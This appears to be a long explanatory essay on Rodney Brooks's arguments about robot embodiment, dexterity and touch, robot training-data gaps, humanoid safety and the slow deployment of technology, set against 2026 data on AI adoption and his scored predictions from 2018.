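Brooks is more precise about what a body adds. In 1991 he distinguished being situated from being embodied, two properties that people often confuse, though a machine can have either without the other. He repeated the definitions in his January 2026 scorecard. A situated robot has "the here and now of the world directly influencing the behavior of the system", rather than working from an abstract description. An embodied robot has a body and experiences the world directly. Its actions are "part of a dynamic with the world" and immediately change what it senses.

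| Brooks's example | Situated | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No |
| A robot that somebody throws into the air, and that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning while sensing only its own motion | No | Yes |
| A robot face that talks with a person and fits its words, tone and expression to what the person says and does | Yes | No |
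| A wheeled warehouse robot that steers around people and moves at a light push, however heavy its load | Yes | Yes |

The fourth robot is his own company's Carter. The middle two best show the difference between being situated and being embodied. The thrown robot has no information about the room, but when it swings an arm, its spin changes and it senses the change at once. The face responds to the person in front of it without pushing on anything, so Brooks counts it as embodied only in its presence. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since the thrown robot's spin is surely also part of the here and now. By the same definitions, a program that monitors and adjusts a power grid would be situated without having a body, which is relevant to whether a takeover would need robots.

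Brooks used this distinction in what he called the most important sentence of the scorecard. He thinks the methods companies use to train robots to walk and handle things either ignore forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, so the robots end up merely situated, "just apps with legs and arms", like characters in a video game. A game character can shut a door by playing an animation. A robot helping an old person at home has to slow a heavy door before it slams, and a picture of the room doesn't show how heavy the door is. If the person grabs the robot's arm to avoid falling, the robot has to take their weight without pulling them over.

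Brooks makes an exception for suction grippers, which cameras alone may be enough to train. Once the machine has chosen a spot and a suction cup, the vacuum secures the grip as the soft cup and the packaging adapt to each other. He credits these grippers with real progress since 2018 at picking things out of jumbled piles. A general-purpose hand is different because its whole value lies in how it adapts.

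### The argument about dexterity

Brooks applied this argument in full to hands in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Companies want humanoids to take over manual jobs without anyone rearranging the workplace, so the robots need hands about as good as a person's. Researchers have been trying to build such hands since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

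Humanoid companies hope to get around this with data. Tesla has workers wear a helmet and backpack with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, and the company Figure plans to train its robots on first-person video of people. Other groups have a person steer a robot through the same 10- to 30-second action hundreds of times, then train a neural network to imitate the recordings.

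Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, noted that the recordings from steered robots contain no wrist forces, no touch, and little finger control beyond opening and closing. He guessed that they were precise to one to three centimeters. Such recordings are good enough for folding towels, but many of the fifteen tasks Holson has proposed for a humanoid Olympics need more, even though an eight-year-old can do them all. The tasks include hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

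The hope behind all this recording comes from speech recognition, image labeling and LLMs, which improved enormously once engineers let networks learn from examples. Brooks replied that none of them learned from truly raw data:

- Speech systems typically cut sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. Engineers had developed much of this processing to squeeze intelligible speech down telephone lines.
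- Image networks look for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture. Kunihiko Fukushima took this arrangement from research on the brains of cats and monkeys.
- Before an LLM sees any text, a separate program breaks the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. English needs about 50,000 different ones.

In each case, people had long known how to record the signal and play it back to somebody far away, so they knew which parts of it mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch.

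Brooks then tried to show how much touch contributes. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles a lot and takes about four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some touch nerves detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force.

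Brooks concluded that companies are collecting the wrong data, because a video records where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or what they felt. He thinks they are also teaching robots the wrong thing. The usual methods produce a "policy", a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. Brooks suspects that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, a robot would have to learn both to plan and to adjust.

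The match videos support Brooks less than they seem to. The woman still lit the match without touch, and, as one reader commented, someone who has suddenly lost a sense is a poor guide to a machine that never had it. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives fairly independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and that nobody without touch could pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into. That is a good argument that human-level dexterity requires touch, but a robot might still do a lot of useful work mostly by sight.

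LLMs are an awkward precedent for Brooks because, as he admits in the same essay, they became fluent without experience of the world. Researchers had widely expected that a machine would need such experience to master language. Brooks uses his point about specially prepared data to explain why hands are different. That explanation is now somewhat weaker, because since about 2020 engineers have built leading image systems without the layers that Fukushima modeled on animal brains. These systems learn more of the structure from very large numbers of pictures.

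Some groups do record more than video. In May 2025, Brooks wrote in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that people who steer humanoids sometimes wear gloves that record forces as well as finger movements. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT mounted a robot hand with touch sensors about 10 centimeters from the operator's own hand. The operator's fingers drive the robot's and feel resistance at the joints. Brooks praised this setup as a step beyond video. In September 2026, a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *CoRL 2026重磅开源！Sharpa世界联觉模型实现真实扰动鲁棒手内操作*, described a system from the company Sharpa that uses sparse touch readings to move objects around within a robot hand.

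### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's main complaint is that robots have too little data of any kind. In an August 2025 editorial in Science Robotics, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a leading model. The largest reported robot data set held about one year of data.

It's easy to check the first figure roughly. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumed a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word. Someone who read at that speed day and night would get through

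300 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 1.3 ≈ 205 million tokens a year

and in 100,000 years would read about 20 trillion tokens. That is in the range that developers were reporting for their training sets in 2024 and 2025. Sawtell-Rickson's own answer was 20,000 years, because he started from a much smaller amount of text.

Goldberg wrote that a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years at current rates of data collection, but those rates have risen. According to AI Engineer (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence had about 10,000 hours of successful demonstrations after six months, or a little over a year of continuous recording. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours in a year, or more than 11 years of continuous recording. Goldberg's September 2026 estimate of 10 to 100 years implies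 that the gap shrank in about a year from a factor of 100,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000.

He doubts that video and simulation will close the rest of the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't reliably recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers from a flat picture. Simulation can produce as much data as anyone wants, but friction and small deformations are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

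*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay written in reply to the data-gap argument, is more hopeful. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for the language model Llama 2, and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot working nonstop would need about 6,300 years. The essay multiplies this by ten, because much of the data would be useless, and rounds up to 70,000 years. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots and supposes that simulation and videos of people each stretch the robot data tenfold:

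70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

The cost would be around a billion dollars. The time needed depends heavily on the two factors of ten, which multiply only if robots learn different things from simulation and video. If they learn the same things from both, it would take 7 years. If they learn little about contact from either, as Brooks and Goldberg fear, it would take 70. The robots would also have to do varied work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years, but all of it came from sorting packages.

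Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering to build robots good enough to sell, then let them collect data on the job. That is Ambi's business, so he has a stake in this advice. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disagrees with the enthusiasts mainly about when. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, interviewed for Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, said his company aims to build models that in principle let any robot do any task. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, the field was divided enough in May 2025 that six leading roboticists held a formal debate at a conference in Atlanta on whether "data will solve robotics and automation".

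### What robots could do by late 2026

Some of the best results of 2026 came from LLMs, which learn mostly from text and images. Goldberg told Scallan that in late 2025 one of his students had returned to the old idea of having an LLM write the code that controls a robot. This gets around part of the data gap, because the model can apply what it has already learned about geometry and programming.

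The company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time in November, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It picked up bread with tongs 90 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the older model. It was also the first model to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. The robot had no sense of touch, and the model took about 10 seconds to decide on each set of movements, during which the arms couldn't adjust.

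Tying a knot by sight, even slowly, is at least partial evidence against the strong form of Brooks's argument. When a reader suggested that slow robots might still be useful, he replied that he wasn't arguing about speed and that the current approaches wouldn't be able to learn the tasks at all. But he was criticizing companies that train robots on videos of hands, and GPT-6.2 Astra used a different method. It also failed more than half the time.

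Robots do much better when an AI can prepare for particular tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a two-armed robot running programs that researchers had developed with Anthropic's model. The robot succeeded in 92.1 percent of trials across eight tasks, without using the model during the trials.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests into one index, on which two LLMs rank above every model built specifically for robots. But the best LLM finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground, which evaluates robot models for their developers, calculates that the share finished would rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, but to only about a quarter at the slower pace of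 the previous two years. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but on the five tests that Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in those months.

Companies still build specialized models. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that one from the Chinese company Manifold AI had ranked first on a simulated test, ahead of systems from OpenAI and Nvidia. Its success score was 36.05, so it failed most of the time.

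Other tests fit Brooks's complaint about bodies better. Anthropic found that when LLMs controlled a robot arm at a low level, newer models got better at reaching for and grasping objects but completed whole tasks at most 5.5 percent of the time. They did better when they could call on pretrained robot policies. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four leading LLMs beat specialized models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialized model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One LLM recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until somebody told it to use the handles. The two strongest LLMs scored zero for manipulation in a new test based on jobs such as making coffee and bubble tea, according to the headline of 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」*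 (2026).

Brooks was too confident that robots without touch couldn't learn such tasks, at least those involving string and cloth. His case is much stronger for hands with many fingers, which the RoboColiseum report lists among the LLMs' obvious weaknesses, and for work that a robot must get right nearly every time.

### Why a falling humanoid is dangerous

A walking humanoid would still be unsafe to stand beside even if it had better hands. People walk on springy legs, with tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next. Brooks explained in the dexterity essay that today's humanoids are stiff, and their motors pump a lot of energy into the legs whenever the robot starts to lose its balance. If the robot recovers, it gets rid of that energy by pushing against the ground, but if it falls, its legs can swing freely and hit anyone nearby.

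Small humanoids can feel harmless, but the danger grows quickly with size. Suppose a robot is 0.9 meters tall, weighs 10 kilograms and has its center of mass halfway up. If it topples to the floor, gravity releases roughly

10 × 9.8 × 0.45 ≈ 44 joules

Now double its height and keep the same proportions and materials. The robot is twice as tall, twice as wide and twice as deep, so its mass is eight times as great, and its center of mass has twice as far to fall:

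80 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 706 joules

That is 16 times as much energy.

Brooks got a different answer in his September 2025 essay, where he reasoned from force = mass × acceleration that a robot twice the size needs 2³ = 8 times as much energy. But that formula gives the force, which must be multiplied by distance to get energy. The distance also doubles, so the answer is again 16. His eight would be correct for legs that swing at the same speed in both robots. In January 2026 he summarized the essay by saying that the danger is "roughly cubicly proportional to the weight of the robot". Taken literally, that would make the larger robot 8³ = 512 times as dangerous, but he presumably meant the cube of its height. The correct figure for a fall, 16, makes his warning stronger than the September figure did, but much weaker than the January wording.

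Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size humanoid while it walks. He has noticed that many manufacturers are now making light robots, which are less dangerous but can't carry much or support an old person who leans on them. In a comment on his essay, someone writing for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, pointed out that factories routinely separate robots from workers. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks told him not to expect one that soon.

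The usual safety equipment doesn't solve the problem either. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but cutting power to a balancing robot may make it fall on someone. Brooks's Baxter and Sawyer robots had a circuit that used the motors as brakes, so their arms wouldn't drop quickly when the power went off. In January 2026 he wrote that something similar might be possible for humanoids, but that somebody would still have to invent it.

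## Why do roboticists expect AI to spread slowly?

Brooks would still expect robots to spread slowly even if they had good hands and were safe to stand beside. Somebody has to manufacture each robot, and most buyers already own equipment that works. Deployment friction is a name for the costs, habits, rules and supply limits that delay wide use of a working technology. Overlooking this friction is the last of the seven errors Brooks identifies, the one about the speed of deployment.

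Copying software costs almost nothing, and a company can withdraw a bad feature with little loss. But each additional piece of hardware costs real money, so owners keep using what they have. In the MIT Technology Review version of his essay, Brooks expected many of the cars on sale in 2017 to still be on the road in 2040, which limits how soon every car could drive itself. The US Air Force still flew the B-52H bomber, which it introduced in 1961, and planned to keep it until at least 2040.

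Factories are Brooks's best example of slow adoption. He had seen PCs there still running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because they did one job reliably and nobody wanted to disturb them. Most factories depend on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays, which are switches in which current through a coil of wire moves a metal contact. Engineers still program the controllers as though they were wiring together 24-volt relays, with the "coil" as the basic unit. To change how a factory runs, consultants typically spend weeks working out what is there before tradespeople rewire it. One major manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. The day he wrote this, Tesla was advertising for technicians to work on such controllers at its car factory in Fremont, California.

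These examples show that old equipment lasts a long time, but not necessarily that new technology spreads slowly. The air force has repeatedly given its B-52s new weapons and electronics. A factory could likewise keep its 1968-style controllers and let an AI system decide what to make each day.

### The four time scales

Brooks extended the argument to software in August 2026. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argued that people make bad forecasts because they see one kind of change happening quickly and assume the others will keep up.

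- **Research ideas** take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. A gold rush often follows, with major improvements every six months or so.
- **Hype** can grow much faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, and a year later almost every bus with AI advertising had one.
- **Deployment at scale**, from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware.
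- **Reshaping the world's economy** takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale. His examples include sailing ships, domestic electrification, commercial air travel and container shipping.

Software spreads slowly, he explained, because some businesses wait to see how others get on and some don't want to change how they work. Bell Labs started developing the Unix operating system in 1969. Companies were selling versions of it 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became dominant. Linux, a free relative of Unix, followed in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. It now runs on billions of mobile devices and most of the machines behind online services.

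Brooks's hardware example was driverless cars. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway near Munich. The idea didn't seem practical to most people until 2007, when DARPA held a race for driverless cars in a mock city. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012 and in a Waymo taxi in San Francisco the night before he wrote the essay. Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles there, a tiny number compared with the city's ordinary cars. His taxi dropped him at the wrong place, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

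The lengths depend heavily on which start and end dates Brooks chooses. Microsoft sold the main rival to Linux, so 2012 is a very late date for Linux's adoption. Much of the driverless-car chronology counts as research under Brooks's own scheme, so it provides little evidence of how long deployment takes once a taxi service works. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and ports around the world were rebuilt for containers in well under 50 years.

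A better example is one of Brooks's own inventions, a method he presented in March 1985 for a robot to make a map as it moves. The robot's estimate of its position drifts, but when it recognizes a place it has already visited, it can correct that estimate and all the ones since the earlier visit. Two researchers in Toulouse, Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, presented the same idea at the same conference. Brooks wrote in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the method took thirty years to start becoming practical, although hundreds of people worked on it. Cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers were producing in huge numbers for deep learning, finally made the camera-based version practical at large scale. So a technology can be held back for decades by a missing part and then spread quickly because another industry has paid for that part. Robots could benefit from today's spending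 on AI in the same way.

### Generative AI has many users

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is a good test of the claim about software. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2026, 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Among people with jobs, 40.5 percent used it for work. The tracker also reports that generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach about 44 percent of workers.

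Generative AI has reached mass adoption far faster than Brooks's figure of 20 years, if adoption is measured as he measured it for Linux, by the number of machines running the software. Most people already owned a phone or a computer, and many could try a chatbot for free.

The recent trend is less clear. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that use at work in the same survey rose from 40.7 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026. The lower August figure could reflect a summer dip or ordinary survey noise, but it means the survey shows no net growth over nine months.

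Firms were still adopting AI over that period. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys and found that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Older Census figures are much lower, partly because the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function.

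Other counts are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. That figure comes from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Those customers may not be typical, and the figure excludes the use of free tools. In a November 2025 survey of executives, firms employing 78 percent of the workforce had adopted AI.

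*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains how such different figures can all be reasonable. Only 0.9 percent of American firms have at least 250 employees, but they employ 56 percent of the people who work for American firms. If all of those large firms used AI and no others did, a survey of firms would show almost no adoption, while a count of employees would show that most worked at a firm that used AI. Neither figure measures how much anyone uses it. In a November 2025 survey, only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

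### How much work has changed

In August 2026, American workers used generative AI for 5.3 percent of their working hours, and it saved them 2.1 percent of their total hours. In a 40-hour week, that is about 50 minutes per worker on average, or two hours for each person who uses AI at work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows the share of hours saved rising from a low level, 1.6 percent in early 2025, to 2.2 percent in early 2026.

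The time AI saves varies widely among workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 38,375 American adults that summer. In the survey, 55 percent of workers didn't use AI regularly, while 9 percent said it saved them at least eight hours a week. That 9 percent accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their ten main tasks they used AI for, and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the paper (2026), more than 80 percent of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent had at least half. At least half of the people who did a given task used AI for it in less than 3 percent of cases. People with similar jobs often differ in whether they use AI, which suggests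 that most employers haven't rebuilt those jobs around it.

Executives reported little change either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 percent of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. In a Census survey from about the same time, 95.7 percent of firms reported that AI had no effect on their total employment (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026).

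These surveys support Brooks's distinction between selling a product and changing how a business works. But a question about hours spent using AI measures the use of chatbots better than the use of agents that work overnight while the user is asleep. The executives also answered before the more capable agents of 2026 arrived.

### The effect on the economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate the AI boom's effect on GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't add to American GDP, so the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, the total was about 0.6 percent.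 Furman stressed that the estimates came from just one model.

Furman's figures measure the demand created by building data centers and by investors feeling richer, not the value of the work that AI does. In the model, the buildout would raise GDP by the same amount even if the computers sat idle. He left productivity gains out of the calculation. He believes a small gain has begun, but called the signs of it "debatable and not large".

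Others think the gains are already visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported a Stanford economist's view that the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. Measured productivity first dips while firms spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology, then rises once the reorganization takes effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) accepted that American productivity had been growing faster but thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI. They still expected AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

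Brooks's scheme implies a small effect after four years. So does the view that AI will transform the economy in 15 years, since firms would still be in the early part of the J-curve. The data are evidence against predictions of an economic transformation by 2026, but they can't yet distinguish a 15-year transformation from a 50-year one.

### When hardware spreads quickly

Brooks himself gave a good counterexample in his January 2026 scorecard, where he listed SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket among the things that had surprised him. SpaceX launched it 46 times in its first eight years, up to the start of 2018, and 536 times in the next eight, nearly 12 times as often.

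Brooks called this sustained growth of 38 percent a year, very high for any complex technology. The figure describes the running total:

(582 ÷ 46)^(1/8) ≈ 1.37

That is 37 percent, or 38 percent including the 11 launches of the larger Falcon Heavy. Annual launches can grow at a different rate from the running total.

Falcon 9 avoided many of the usual obstacles to adoption. SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches, mostly to build its Starlink satellite network, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of cautious buyers to reorganize. It also landed and reused its boosters. Brooks mentioned an even faster case, the V-2 missile. Germany fired 3,172 armed V-2s in the last eight months of the Second World War. There too, a single organization wanted the rockets and could order their use.

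The data centers behind AI are another example. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reported that the combined capital investment of five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) grew from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, with more than $800 billion projected for 2026. That is extremely fast growth for something made of concrete, chips and power equipment. Again, a few rich companies made the decisions and bought largely for their own businesses.

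Hardware can spread quickly when one or a few organizations control both supply and demand. A robot maker that ran its own warehouses would have that advantage, but a company selling robots to thousands of small factories or millions of households would not. Even Falcon 9, which built on decades of earlier rocket engineering, took about 16 years from its first flight to reach 582 launches.

### Are the cycles getting shorter?

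A reader of the August essay agreed that technology cycles are longer than people expect but asked whether they were shrinking, perhaps to 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied "You are wrong" and called this the "this time is different" mistake. He compared the reader to people who want to be alive when Jesus returns, and said the only reason to expect an exception was the wish to be among the chosen.

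Brooks answered a reasonable question poorly. The reader had asked about a trend, which is a matter of dates, and he responded by guessing at the reader's motives. His own examples seem to support the suggestion that adoption is getting faster. Domesticated animals and sailing ships spread over many centuries, whereas electrification and container shipping took decades. Saying that each took "over 50 years" hides this difference. Comparing generative AI with personal computers also suggests faster adoption, at least if adoption only means having users.

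Brooks is right that past cases should count for a lot. People have often wrongly predicted that a technology would transform the economy within a few years, so anyone making that prediction about AI needs a specific reason. But a run of similar cases only makes an exception unlikely, not impossible. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next case will be an exception is 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* cases without one. Brooks named five technologies that had reshaped the economy slowly, which would give AI a 1 in 7 chance of being different. With 50 such cases, the chance would fall to 1 in 52.

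Neither number is a serious forecast, because Brooks picked the examples and the rule assumes AI is like the earlier technologies. Someone who expects AI to be an exception would dispute that assumption, because AI can do some of the work of writing its own instructions and helping customers install it, which earlier technologies couldn't do.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, they expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Brooks reasons mostly from how long earlier technologies took to spread, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on what would hold AI back. Much of their argument applies to software that has nothing to do with robots.

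*AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides on the work use programming as an example. LLMs are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps, and a later stage of adaptation brings extreme personalization. A sudden improvement in the LLM directly speeds up only the first step, progress in methods.

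Factories went through something similar with electricity. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that older factories had a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but manufacturers had to redesign their plants to benefit from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety slows adoption wherever mistakes could cause serious harm. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individual people will do, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Safety also slows learning. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars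 took over two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

The strongest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario of very rapid progress. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. A chatbot can fit into existing work much as a human assistant does, so nobody has to redesign the hospital first. The group also disputes the lesson from driverless cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, which suggests that driverless cars were slow to arrive because their software needed too much data, and future systems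 may need far less.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this. They noted that people may have adopted generative AI faster than PCs because it costs much less to try, and that most used it only a little. The AI Futures Project answered that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

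The 2026 surveys partly support both sides. Individuals did adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as the AI Futures Project said, but the typical firm has changed little, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The typical firm matters most for national productivity, but the AI Futures Project was more concerned with governments, armed forces and AI companies, which already use AI to speed up their own research. Slow average adoption across the economy is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI could become powerful in the few organizations that adopt it first. The AI Futures Project conceded that industries that need new robots and refitted factories face higher barriers.

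## What did Brooks predict in 2018, and how does he score himself?

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions that reflected his belief in slow adoption. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild predictions about AI without taking responsibility for whether they were right, and said he would take responsibility for his own. He chose a span of 32 years because he would be 95 at the end of it and probably too tired to argue about the results, and because 32 is a power of 2.

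In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) wrote that he had been responding to fears that truck driving and all other manual labor would soon disappear, and to hopes that safe roads and a refuge on Mars would soon arrive. He wanted to temper those expectations.

Brooks based his dates mostly on how much of each technology already existed. He considered electric cars easy because carmakers could keep most of the car and had a century of experience with brakes, seats and windshield wipers. If nobody had demonstrated something even in a laboratory, he put it a long way off. He then added time for people to adopt each technology, though he knew it might not be enough. For example, engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet by 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. Brooks admitted that his method would have had everyone using it by about 2010,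 but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of traffic.

### Three tables and three labels

The post has 43 forecasts in three tables: 18 about cars, 14 about robotics and AI, and 11 about space travel. Some forecasts have several dates. The one about a robot that can get around almost any American home, for instance, has separate dates for a laboratory demonstration, an expensive product and an affordable one. There are 53 dates in all, and nearly all of them have one of three labels.

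| Label | Example | Brooks is right if |
|---|---|---|
| NET (no earlier than) | Cargo lands on Mars for people to use later, NET 2026 | No such cargo lands before 2026 |
| BY | A private company launches people to the edge of space, BY 2018 | It happens by the end of 2018 |
| NIML (not in my lifetime) | Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in long sealed tubes, runs regularly between two cities | No such service starts before 2050 |

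A few forecasts set a window with both a NET and a BY date. For example, Brooks expected companies to be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but no earlier than 2022.

In his first review, Brooks (2019) introduced a color scheme for scoring his predictions. Green means he was accurate. Red means he was too pessimistic, because something happened sooner than he had said it could. Blue means he was too optimistic, usually because a BY date had passed without the event happening. He used a lighter blue for NET forecasts that he had marked green but that still hadn't come true years later.

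Brooks grades his own predictions, and some are hard to grade. He predicted that investors would realize, no earlier than 2021, that a start-up needs more than deep learning to pay off, but he conceded in the same row that there would be no way to know exactly when that happened. Another prediction, that there would be academic "rumblings" about the limits of deep learning BY 2017, was already true when he posted it on January 1, 2018.

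Brooks tried to be precise, and he predicted that people would claim that events he had forecast for later dates had already happened. Within months he was complaining about changing definitions. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he attacked a suggestion that governments should ask pedestrians to behave considerately around driverless cars. He objected that the cars were supposed to fit into existing streets, and now everybody else would have to adapt to them.

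### Did the dates stay the same?

Brooks promised in 2019 not to edit the original post, and he copies its tables from one scorecard to the next. In January 2026 he repeated that he had never changed the text of the first three columns (the forecasts, the dates and his comments from 2018), but one date has changed.

The forecast is for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day. The original post dates it NET 2022, as do the scorecards of January 2019, 2020 and 2021. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) marks the forecast as correct and gives its date as NET 2021. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) also gives NET 2021. Brooks used that date again in July 2026, when he wrote that the tables had their original dates.

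This looks like a slip. Brooks treated the forecast as newly settled in January 2022, which fits NET 2022, but he could have settled NET 2021 a year earlier. He may have copied the wrong year from a forecast two rows above. The change didn't improve his score, because by his standards no such service started before 2022 and the forecast is correct with either date. Waymo opened a service with nobody in the driver's seat to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and anyone who counts that would have to mark both dates wrong.

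Every other date in the July 2026 tables matches the original post. In 2019, Brooks also fixed a typo in one forecast and said so at the time.

### How the scoring changed

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) refused to let other forecasters blame Covid for their misses. He argued that something unexpected always gets in the way, and that his forecasts were about exactly that. He held himself to the same standard in July 2026, when one company's change of plans made one of his own forecasts wrong and he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

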